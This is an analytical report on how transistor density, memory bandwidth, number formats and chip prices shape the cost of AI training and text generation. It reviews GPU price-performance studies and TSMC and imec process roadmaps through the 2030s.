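# Transistor density and the cost of large-scale AI training and inference through the 2030s

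## What is being forecast and how the cost is calculated

Training and running a large AI model consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers on specialised chips in data centres. The price of this arithmetic has fallen for decades, largely because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a circuit, onto each piece of silicon. Many AI forecasts extend this decline into the 2030s. Some assume that transistors will become still denser. Others rely on the huge volumes in which AI chips now sell, or on manufacturing experience, citing Wright's law, under which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

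This report measures computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

### From wafer to data centre

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) describes how a factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it through a mask, etches the pattern into the material underneath, and repeats the cycle until the transistors and the wiring above them are complete. This takes hundreds of steps. Manufacturers call each generation of the process a node and give it a name such as N3 or N2, in which the number is a label, not a measured length. The machines treat the whole wafer at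 once, so on a given node a wafer costs about the same to process however many transistors the design puts on it.

The factory's customers then have the wafer cut into dies, the individual chips, and tested. The share of dies that work is the yield. For example, NVIDIA (2022) reports that the die of its H100, a graphics processor (GPU) built for AI, has an area of 814 mm² and 80 billion transistors, a transistor density of about 98 million per square millimetre. A wafer has enough area for at most 86 such dies, but fewer fit because some area is wasted at its round edge. NVIDIA switches on only 132 of the die's 144 processing blocks, a common practice that allows dies with a small defect to be used.

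The H100 die holds little memory. Its largest shared store is 50 megabytes of SRAM, fast memory built from the same kind of transistors as the processor. A language model needs thousands of times more, so it is stored in DRAM, the slower main memory outside the processor. AI chips use a stacked version of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the H100 has five HBM stacks holding 80 gigabytes. Advanced packaging, a manufacturing step with its own costs, fixes the processor and stacks so closely together that they work as one chip. Four or eight of the finished modules go into a server, fast links join the servers into a cluster, and the data centre supplies electricity and removes heat. Of all these parts, denser transistors directly improve only the silicon.

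### What Moore claimed in 1965

The best-known regularity in the field began as a statement about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. If processing and packaging a chip costs K, and a chip with n components has a yield of Y(n), then each working component costs

K / (n × Y(n)).

For simple circuits, adding components spreads K over more of them, so each one costs less. Past some point, yield falls faster than n grows, and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the size with the lowest cost per component at about 50 components in 1965, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. The doubling describes this lowest-cost size, and manufacturers could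 always fit more components on a circuit at a higher cost for each.

*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) dropped the cost condition and plotted the most complex circuits of each year. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 in their growth since 1959 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to layouts that wasted less space. The gains from layout were running out, so he expected the doubling to slow to every two years. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) linked the two versions by arguing that costs rise so steeply beyond the cheapest size that the most complex chip on the market can never be far from it. He also remarked that the term "Moore's Law" had come to cover "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

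There was a decent economic reason for letting density stand in for cost. Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes the relation as an identity:

cost per transistor = (processing cost per area of good silicon) × (area per transistor).

For decades the first factor, the cost per unit area of finished silicon, hardly changed. The lithography specialist Chris Mack, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, attributes this to larger wafers, better yields and faster machines. When cost per area is flat, halving a transistor's area halves its cost. Flamm calculates that cost per transistor then falls 21% a year if a new node arrives every three years, and almost 30% if one arrives every two. According to EEJournal's *Re-interpreting Moore's Law*, people came to expect density to double about every two years, and cost, performance and power consumption to improve with it. But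 Mack reported in 2015 that cost per area had been rising about 10% a year, and when it rises, a forecast of density alone is not enough to forecast cost.

### Four quantities that go by the name of "the cost of compute"

The price of chip performance is what a buyer pays per unit of peak speed, in dollars per FLOP/s. Its inverse, price-performance, has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 after adjusting for inflation, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI. The estimate uses the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which no real job reaches.

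The cost of a fixed computation, say 10^24 FLOP, includes electricity, buildings and the time chips sit idle, as well as the chips themselves. It can stay the same even as chips get cheaper if memory or the network can't keep up with the chips.

The cost of the largest training run can rise while the other two fall, because developers may buy much more computation as it gets cheaper. A record training bill is therefore not evidence that computation has become expensive. An Epoch AI analysis that Grunewald and Phenicie cite attributes about 40% of the growth in training computation to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to better chips.

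The last quantity is the price of a fixed level of AI capability, such as answers as good as GPT-3's. Better algorithms lower this price even when the hardware stays the same. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin gives the example of Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that came close to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after three hours of training costing under $100. The example somewhat overstates the trend, because the $100 paid only for adjusting a base model that Meta had already trained at its own expense, and Constantin notes that such small models lack the flexibility of large ones. Still, a forecaster who treats a fall in the price of capability as a fall in the price of hardware will overestimate progress in chips.

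Price also differs from cost because it includes the seller's profit, and one firm's price is the next firm's cost. What NVIDIA charges for an H100 is a cost to the cloud company that buys it, and the cloud company's rental price is a cost to the AI developer. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI counts NVIDIA's chips at their selling price and Google's at roughly what Google pays to have them made. Savings in production do not always reach the buyer. Flamm describes this with a pass-through rate, the change in price for each dollar of change in production cost. The rate equals one in a perfectly competitive industry with constant returns to scale, and can be higher or lower where a few firms dominate.

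### The cost of one FLOP

For a fixed computation, the quantities combine as follows:

cost per FLOP = (amortised hardware + power + building and operation) / (peak speed × utilisation × hours used).

When speed is in FLOP/s, the hours have to be converted to seconds. Amortised hardware cost is the purchase price multiplied by the fraction of the chip's life that the job takes up. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real computation achieves. Constantin gives an observed range of 30% to 75%.

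Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $26,000 in 2025. The chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number, and with 16 bits it is about 10^15 FLOP/s. NVIDIA's product table lists about twice that, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, which ordinary training does not allow. Suppose the chip runs around the clock for four years, or 126 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, and draws its full 700 watts, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

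| | One H100 over four years | A training run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Computation done | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Chip | $26,000 | $51 million |
| Electricity for the chip | $2,450 | $4.9 million |
| Sum | $28,450 | $56 million |

One dollar spent on H100s buys about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, and electricity adds slightly less than 10% to the chip cost. At this rate, training GPT-3 would account for about $160,000 of H100 cost. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses more than 300 times as much compute as GPT-3 did, and ten times the public estimate for GPT-4.

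Only two of these inputs, the chip's price and its peak speed, depend much on transistor density. If utilisation drops to 30%, the cost rises from $56 million to $75 million. If the owner retires the chips after two years, the chip portion of the cost doubles to $103 million. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak speed and would nearly halve the total cost, if the training still works and utilisation doesn't fall.

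The sum is also too low because it covers only the chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives an all-in power draw of 1,370 watts per chip, almost twice what the chip itself draws. It lists hourly rates from $1.17 for the largest cloud companies to $1.78 at retail, compared with 81 cents in the calculation above. At those rates, the same run costs between $81 million and $124 million. This still excludes the staff, the data, and the experiments and failed attempts that come before a successful run.

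Amortisation also hides the size of the initial purchase. To finish 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s at once, which cost some $750 million to buy. Only 7% of that is charged to the run, because the cost is spread over four years. The developer takes the risk that there won't be enough other work for the chips during the rest of that period.

### Why memory matters more for generating text than for training

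So far one FLOP has been as good as another. But a chip can only calculate with numbers that have reached it, and Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, express this limit with the standard roofline model:

achievable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte fetched).

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data arrives from memory, which is 3.35 trillion bytes per second on the H100. Dividing the chip's peak speed by this rate gives about 295, the number of operations it must perform on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy.

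Training mostly clears that bar. The chip works on thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at the same time, and every parameter it fetches serves all of them. Reading a user's prompt works the same way. Writing the answer does not, because the model produces one token, takes it as input, and only then produces the next, fetching its parameters afresh each time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, accordingly describe generation as inherently memory bound. For the Chinese model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) puts the bytes needed per FLOP at roughly 100 times as many in generation as in reading the prompt. (Training in which a model learns from answers it has itself generated is a mixture of the two.)

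Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes in total. To generate one token for a single user, an H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to fetch the parameters from memory and 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

The remedy is to serve many users together, so that each fetch of the parameters produces one token for every one of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the number of simultaneous requests at which fetching and arithmetic take equally long:

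b* = (bytes per parameter × peak speed) / (2 × memory bandwidth).

For 16-bit numbers on an H100, this again comes to about 295. Until the number of simultaneous requests reaches that level, doubling it halves the model's cost per token. Further requests slow all of them down and save nothing. Measured savings are smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports tests by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, compared with the factor of six that perfect sharing would have achieved.

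One reason for the shortfall is that Erdil's simple formula covers only short texts. For each request, a model also stores intermediate results for all the input and output so far in a key-value cache. By Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 3 8B needs 537 megabytes of cache for a text of about 4,000 tokens. An H100 holding the model's 16 gigabytes of parameters has room for about 119 such requests, less than half of the 295 needed to keep it busy. A text of 128,000 tokens, longer than the original model accepts, would need 17.2 gigabytes, and the chip would have room for only three such requests.

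The costs of training and of generating text can therefore change at different rates, and hardware trends alone would make the cost of generation fall more slowly. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and that HBM became more expensive per unit of bandwidth between 2023 and 2025. Yet the cost of generation has recently fallen faster than chip prices would suggest. In benchmarks from April 2026 that NVIDIA quotes, the same open model cost $0.09 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.02 on its successor, the B200. Epoch AI puts the performance per dollar of the GB200, which is from the same generation, at only about 1.8 times the H100's. The benchmarks do not isolate the effect of hardware, because the B200 ran different software and served each user somewhat more slowly.

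## Price records: how much AI computation a dollar buys

To measure how fast computation gets cheaper, researchers collect the prices and peak speeds of many chips, divide speed by price, and fit a line to the results on a logarithmic scale, on which steady percentage growth looks straight. If speed per dollar grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles every

ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

Three such studies put the growth at 33%, 41% and 49% a year. Over ten years, the lowest rate would multiply the computation a dollar buys by 17 and the highest by 54.

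### Three price series

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two datasets of GPUs and dropped the models from before 2006, which predate general-purpose computing on GPUs. This left 470 models from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, released up to 2021, many of them gaming cards. Their 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, partly because they were based on fewer chips. For the 26 models that researchers had used to train well-known AI systems, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval was 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference may be due to chance. Epoch AI also suspected that AI laboratories had moved up to better GPUs over the years, which would make this subset seem to improve faster than the hardware did.

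*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only the type of chip that most AI developers use. It has specifications for 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, but launch prices for only 68, because NVIDIA rarely publishes a price for its top models and often negotiates bulk deals. The GPUs' 16-bit speed rose 62.3% a year, their launch prices 14.8% and their speed per dollar 40.8%. Prices of each year's fastest GPUs rose 22.7% a year.

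Memory improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew by 4.6% to 7.8% a year, depending on the type of memory, and capacity per dollar by 9.0% to 11.4%. At those rates, bandwidth per dollar doubles every 9 to 15 years. Generating text depends mainly on bandwidth, so the amount of text these chips could generate per dollar grew far more slowly than 40.8% a year.

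The estimate of 49% a year comes from Epoch AI, which weighted chips by what buyers spent on them. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025 it calculated

speed per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold),

summing over 24 AI chips. A chip that takes half of the quarter's spending therefore has half of the weight. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 36% to 66%. The growth was very uneven. Speed per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled yearly as buyers moved from the H100 to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation.

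| | Epoch AI, 2022 | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 68 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs with known prices | 24 AI chips from six designers |
| Years | 2006–2021 | 2007–2025 | 2023–2025 |
| Speed | Peak, 32-bit | Peak, 16-bit | Peak, operations × bits |
| Weighting | Each model equally | Each model equally | By spending |
| Growth in speed per dollar | 33% a year | 41% a year | 49% a year |

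### Why the rates differ

Inflation accounts for part of the gap between the two recent studies. Epoch AI adjusted for inflation, but Del Sozzo and colleagues did not. Without the adjustment, Epoch AI's figure falls from 49% to 45%.

The number format explains most of the gap between the older study and the others. When Del Sozzo and colleagues measured their own GPUs at 32 bits, speed per dollar grew 31.3% a year, close to the 33% found in 2022. Their 16-bit rate is higher for two reasons. GPUs from before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the series starts with 32-bit speeds and includes the gain from switching. NVIDIA also added matrix units in 2017, which are circuits that only multiply blocks of numbers. Epoch AI tracks ordinary arithmetic units separately and finds that their 16-bit speed grew 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 62% because they switch to matrix units once these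 exist. They defend this choice by arguing that both kinds of unit compete for the same space on the chip. That seems right for a forecast of AI costs, since AI developers use whichever is faster.

The 2026 series is meant to be neutral between number formats. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast with numbers half as long gets the same score in both formats. But the B300, the processor inside NVIDIA's GB300, is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, performing 14,000 trillion operations per second instead of 4,500 trillion, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Its score is therefore 56,000 trillion bit-operations per second at 4 bits and 36,000 trillion at 8 bits. Epoch AI evidently used the 4-bit speed, because it credits the GB300 with roughly 200 times the performance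 of the P100, NVIDIA's 2016 chip, and the ratio is 184 with the 4-bit score but only 118 with the 8-bit score.

Google's and Amazon's in-house chips also raise the average, because Epoch AI's prices for them leave out the designer's profit, unlike its prices for NVIDIA's chips. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up 5% of spending and 11% of the performance bought.

Epoch AI's published quarterly figures give growth of 49% a year. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers this to about 40%, as does leaving out the TPU v6e and Trainium2. Making both changes lowers it to about 30%, below the bottom of the published interval. The original choices are not errors, since developers do use 4-bit numbers and Google does get its chips that cheaply. But the interval reflects only the scatter of twelve quarterly points around a line, and the choice of what to count changes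 the result about as much as that scatter does.

US export rules also affect the average. The H20, which NVIDIA weakened to comply with those rules for China, delivers about a third of the H100's speed per dollar. It accounted for a tenth of spending in early 2025, which lowered that quarter's average by about 9%, and had disappeared from the figures by the end of the year. Some of the growth in the average during 2025 therefore reflects only the H20's disappearance.

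All three series use peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA's peak figures assume a clock rate that the chip can sustain only for a limited time. But peak speed can also understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the 8-bit peak speed of all AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks step by step, grew 4.6-fold. The capacity measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

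### Where the gains came from

To judge whether growth can continue, a buyer needs to know what produced it. NVIDIA's specifications for four of its data-centre chips allow a rough breakdown of the causes. The table assumes that each of the B200's two dies is as large as the H100's die.

| | P100 (2016) | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 15.3 | 21.1 | 80 | 208 |
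| Silicon area (mm²) | 610 | 815 | 814 | about 1,630 |
| Density (millions per mm²) | 25 | 26 | 98 | about 128 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 19 | 125 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Speed per mm² (billion FLOP/s) | 31 | 153 | 1,215 | about 1,380 |

From the P100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose 118-fold. The B200 has 2.7 times as much silicon, 5.1 times as many transistors per square millimetre, and 8.7 times as much speed per transistor. A rise in clock speed from about 1.3 to 1.9 billion cycles per second accounts for a factor of roughly 1.4 in the speed per transistor. Matrix units and other design changes account for the remaining factor of about six.

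The V100 shows the effect of matrix units. NVIDIA released it a year after the P100 with almost the same transistor density and a third more silicon, but its 16-bit speed was more than six times as high. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit matrix units give a roughly tenfold gain over ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, presented a larger figure in 2024, a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that he compared 16-bit speed on the P100 with 4-bit speed on the B200 and assumed that the B200 could skip half of the numbers because they were zero. The shorter format accounts for a factor of four, and skipping zeros accounts for a factor of two.

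#### How much density contributed

One estimate used by AI forecasters is that speed per unit of chip area grows 1.35-fold a year when the number format is held constant. Density contributes a factor of 1.25 in this estimate, and better design contributes the small remainder. Chip specifications from the V100 to the B200 support the estimate. Speed per square millimetre grew 1.37-fold a year over that span and density grew 1.26-fold, so density accounts for almost three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

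The result depends heavily on the starting year. Starting one year earlier, with the P100, includes the introduction of matrix units. Over that longer period, speed per square millimetre grew 1.61-fold a year and density 1.23-fold, so density accounts for less than half of the growth. The estimate also fits recent years poorly. Between the H100 and the B200, density rose by only about 14% a year, because NVIDIA had both chips made on versions of the same process.

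Density had little to do with the jump in speed per dollar after mid-2024. In Epoch AI's data, the GB200, which contains a slightly faster version of the B200, delivers 1.76 times as much speed per dollar as the H100, but only about a quarter more speed per square millimetre of silicon. The rest of the gain came from NVIDIA charging nearly 30% less per square millimetre, a price that depends on production costs and profit margins.

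#### Transistors per chip

Transistor counts per chip can give a different impression from transistor density. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, plots the average count for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, from 1975 to 2025, alongside a line showing a doubling every two years. He concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". He gives no growth rates with the graph, but others can now calculate them because MIT has made the underlying database public (Koomey, *MIT processor database just released*, 2026).

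The dataset in Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* seems to contradict him. Its average processor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. But this calculation uses only the first and last years, so it would not show a slowdown in between. The 2021 figure is also higher than the 54 billion transistors of the A100, NVIDIA's largest chip at the time, so it must describe the largest chips of that year, not a typical processor. Koomey's plot uses the geometric mean of each year's chips, which a few very large chips affect less.

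Neither dataset measures density, because a chip can also gain transistors by getting bigger. From NVIDIA's P100 to its B200, the number of transistors doubled every 2.1 years, almost exactly Moore's rate, but density doubled only every 3.4 years, and NVIDIA used more silicon to make up the difference.

### Which gains can recur

| Source of gain | Factor from P100 to B200 | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
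| Transistor density | 5.1 | Recurs with each denser node |
| More silicon | 2.7 | Recurs only with more dies, which the buyer pays for |
| Matrix units and other design changes | about 6 | Mostly a single step |
| Clock speed | about 1.4 | Small, and costs power |
| 16-bit to 4-bit numbers | 4 | Two more halvings at most |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | Usable only for some models |

Rising density is the only source of gains that has recurred for decades, and judging how long it can continue requires looking at the industry's roadmaps. Single dies can hardly grow any further, because current lithography machines can expose at most 858 mm² at once and the H100's die already takes up 95% of that. NVIDIA can put more dies into one package, as it did with the B200, and the records count the result as one faster chip. But two dies need twice as much silicon, so joining them buys more computation per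 dollar only where it saves money on something else, such as the links between separate chips.

Matrix units gave such a large gain because GPUs had been using most of their silicon for other things. Designers can still take space from functions that AI does not need, as NVIDIA has done. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the B300 has very few of the 64-bit units that scientific computing requires. NVIDIA can therefore gain little more space by removing those units.

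More power lets a chip run more of its transistors at once and at a higher clock speed. The fastest NVIDIA GPU was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. Speed grew far more than power did because each operation now needs less energy. The energy efficiency of leading machine learning hardware improves by 40% each year (Epoch AI, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024). If that rate slows, the same gains in speed per chip will need more electricity and cooling.

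#### How many halvings remain

A number stored in n bits can take at most 2^n values, which is 65,536 at 16 bits, 256 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. Two halvings took chips from 16 bits to 4. Two more would take them to 2 bits, with four possible values, and then to 1 bit, with two, which is as far as halving can go.

Halving the length of the numbers has usually doubled the speed. Two more such halvings would quadruple it, which equals about four years of growth at 41% a year. The gain could be larger, since the B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and the circuits that multiply numbers shrink more than in proportion to the numbers' length. If each halving tripled the speed, two would raise it ninefold, which equals a little over six years of growth. Even on that generous assumption, shorter numbers alone could sustain the trend only until the early 2030s.

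The savings in memory would be smaller. NVIDIA's 4-bit format stores an additional 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits. With the same scaling factor, a 1-bit number would take up 1.5 bits, and the chip would move a third as much data instead of a quarter. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that shorter numbers lose accuracy and that converting to them takes extra work. The 4× figure also depends on developers being able to train and run useful models with numbers that have only two values, which is a strong assumption.

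### Has growth been faster than exponential?

Some forecasters think all three studies look at too short a period. The 2023 essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* starts from a well-known plot by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, which shows calculations per second per dollar since 1900. The points curve upwards on the plot's logarithmic scale, which means the doubling time has been getting shorter. The essay adds one recent point, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card of 2023, and fits a curve by eye.

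This curve has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, and the time shortens each year after that. It implies that computation would become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times on an ordinary exponential trend. According to the essay, other studies find slower growth because each computing technology follows an S-shaped path, starting slowly, speeding up and then flattening. A study of GPUs alone covers one such path and leaves out the jump to whatever replaces them. The long record, from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, includes several jumps.

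This argument has some merit, since a trend fitted to NVIDIA's GPUs in 2016 would have missed the sixfold gain from matrix units a year later. But recent decades count against the claim that growth is accelerating. In a reply to *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a former chip designer calculates how long successive 100-fold improvements in price-performance took. The one that began in 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one that ended with the RX 7600 took eleven. The doubling time therefore rose from 0.9 to 1.4 to 1.7 years, whereas accelerating growth would have shortened it.

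The long-run average also suggests that growth has not been accelerating. An updated version of Kurzweil's plot covers 128 years and shows a total improvement of about 10^21, or one doubling every 1.8 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a current doubling time of 1.7 years. If growth had been accelerating for more than a century, today's rate would be far above the long-run average.

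The years since the essay provide a short but fair test. A doubling time of 0.93 years implies a gain of at least 4.4-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures show a 2.6-fold gain, but they are averages over all purchases, whereas Kurzweil's plot follows the best machine available at each time.

The data behind the curve are also less uniform than they look. The essay's table lists 8-bit speeds alongside 16-bit ones, so switching to a shorter number format looks like faster hardware. Its 16-bit figure for the H100 applies only when the chip skips zeros. Competition could improve price-performance quickly by eroding chip designers' profits and lowering prices, which is the best remaining argument for the curve. But profit margins can fall to zero only once, so this would not produce a curve that keeps getting steeper.

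### Extending the trend to 2035

Growth of 49% a year in computation per dollar from 2025 would make computation 54 times cheaper by 2035. The ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval give factors of 22 and 159, and the 30% version of the series gives about 13. A confidence interval for a fitted trend describes how precisely the data determine the past growth rate, so these figures are not a range of possible outcomes for 2035. Extending the trend assumes that whatever produced the growth will continue to do so, and the data cover only three years and essentially one change of chip generation.

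A fitted trend also doesn't distinguish sources of improvement that can recur from those that are exhausted. Matrix units, the move from 16 to 4 bits and a denser process all raise the line, and extending it assumes that similar gains will come from all of them again. If density were the only source left and the price of silicon per unit area stayed constant, the gains would depend on how fast density grew. Computation would become 9 times cheaper by 2035 at the 1.25-fold annual growth of the late 2010s and early 2020s, but less than 4 times cheaper at the 1.14-fold annual growth between the H100 and the B200.

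Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue at the same rates, because so much of the past gain came from shorter formats and putting several dies in one package. Their doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a specific lower rate to use instead. At the 2022 study's rate of 33% a year, speed per dollar would have risen about 2.2-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, but in Epoch AI's series it rose 2.5-fold. Much of that increase came from a 4-bit format and lower prices per unit of silicon, and the older price records showed no sign of either.

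## Industry roadmaps for transistor density to 2040

Chip companies and research institutes publish roadmaps that give dates and dimensions for manufacturing processes that nobody can yet use. The most detailed come from imec, a Belgian research institute where TSMC, Intel, Samsung and the lithography company ASML develop future processes together. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's AI chips, publishes a shorter list of processes it intends to sell. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), written by engineers from companies and universities around the world, covers about the next 15 years. In all three, projected density grows far more slowly than the doubling every two years that Moore described in 1975.

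### What sets the area of a logic cell

Designers do not place transistors one at a time. They assemble a chip from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. All the cells in a set have the same height, and a cell's width depends on how many gates it contains. (A gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off.) The basic unit of area is therefore

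gate pitch × cell height,

where gate pitch is the distance from the centre of one gate to the centre of the next. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes this product as a widely used proxy for logic density. Halving it doubles the number of gates that fit into a given area.

Cell height is the spacing of the wires above the transistors multiplied by the number of wires, called tracks, that run across the cell. For N2, imec gives a wire spacing of 22 nm and six tracks, so the cell is 132 nm high.

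Manufacturers used to shrink all of these lengths together, but gate pitch now has little room left to shrink. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) expected it to stop at 38 nm, because the gate loses control of the current below a channel length of about 12 nm, the metal contact beside it needs a width of about 14 nm, and the two need insulation between them. Most of the remaining gains have to come from shorter cells with fewer tracks, and manufacturers must build transistors differently to fit them into these cells.

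### Changes in transistor design

From about the 14 nm node, leading-edge chips used FinFETs, in which current flows through an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. Nanosheet transistors replace the fin with a stack of horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. They leak less current when switched off. A narrow stack can also carry as much current as several fins side by side, so the cell height can be smaller. TSMC introduced nanosheets with N2.

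The next change is to move the power wires to the back of the chip. In an advanced chip with conventional wiring, power enters from the front and may pass through 15 or more layers of metal that also carry signals, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). Moving the power wires leaves more room for signal wires at the front, so designers can pack the cells closer together. It also shortens the path to the transistors, which reduces power loss.

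Manufacturers have to leave a gap between the n-type and p-type transistors in a cell. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* describes forksheets, which use an insulating wall in such a gap to let the transistors sit closer together. The first version had a wall 8 to 10 nm thick in the middle of each cell, but later etching steps could wear it away, and it separated gates that about 90% of devices need to share. imec then moved the wall to the edge of the cell, where two neighbouring cells share it and it can be about 15 nm thick. By imec's figures, this reduces the cell's height from 115 nm at A14 to 90 nm at A10. The evidence imec presented for the new version in 2025 came from simulations.

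A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one type of transistor on top of the other, which removes the sideways gap between them. Cells could then shrink to three tracks, compared with 5.5 for nanosheets at A10. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* quotes Intel as finding that CFETs made logic circuits 30% to 50% smaller in its experiments.

CFETs are much harder to make. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes two methods. A factory can build both transistors in a single sequence of steps, which requires etching and filling very deep, narrow structures, or build them separately, which makes each step simpler but requires flipping the wafer twice. Flipping distorts the wafer, which makes the two halves hard to align. imec considers the single sequence closer to production. In 2026, imec raised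 the share of working bottom transistors in its tests from 45% to 85%, but an H100 has 80 billion transistors and can tolerate defects in only a small fraction of them. TSMC has demonstrated a CFET test circuit with about 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

The last change on imec's roadmap replaces the silicon in the channel with two-dimensional materials, which are layers a few atoms thick. A gate can control such a thin channel more easily, so the channel can be shorter. James (2026) reports in *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* that in June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC made such transistors on a standard 300 mm wafer, and 94% of them worked. Their pitch was 50 nm, slightly wider than the gate pitch imec gives for N2, so the demonstration brought no gain in density, but it is evidence that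 ordinary factory equipment can handle the materials. imec places two-dimensional materials at the A2 node in about 2041, and Wccftech gives 2043 from another version of the roadmap.

### TSMC's plans to 2029

TSMC's dates deserve more weight than imec's because customers design products around them. The table combines announcements by TSMC (2025, 2026) with figures from *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). N2P is a slightly improved version of N2.

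| Process | Volume production | Stated gain in density |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | Baseline |
| A16 (power wiring on the back) | 2027 | 7–10% over N2P, whole chip |
| N2U | 2028 | 2–3% over N2P, logic only |
| A14 | 2028 | 23% over N2 for logic, 20% for a whole chip |
| A13 | 2029 | 6% less area than A14 |
| A12 (power wiring on the back) | 2029 | No figure |

From N2 to A13, logic density rises by about 31% in four years, or 7% a year. At that rate it would take ten years to double.

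AI chips will mostly use a separate line of TSMC processes. TSMC designed A16 and A12 for data centres and plans a new process in this line every two years. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2. If so, a data-centre chip moving from N2P to A12 would become 28% to 32% denser by 2029, about the same gain as on the other line.

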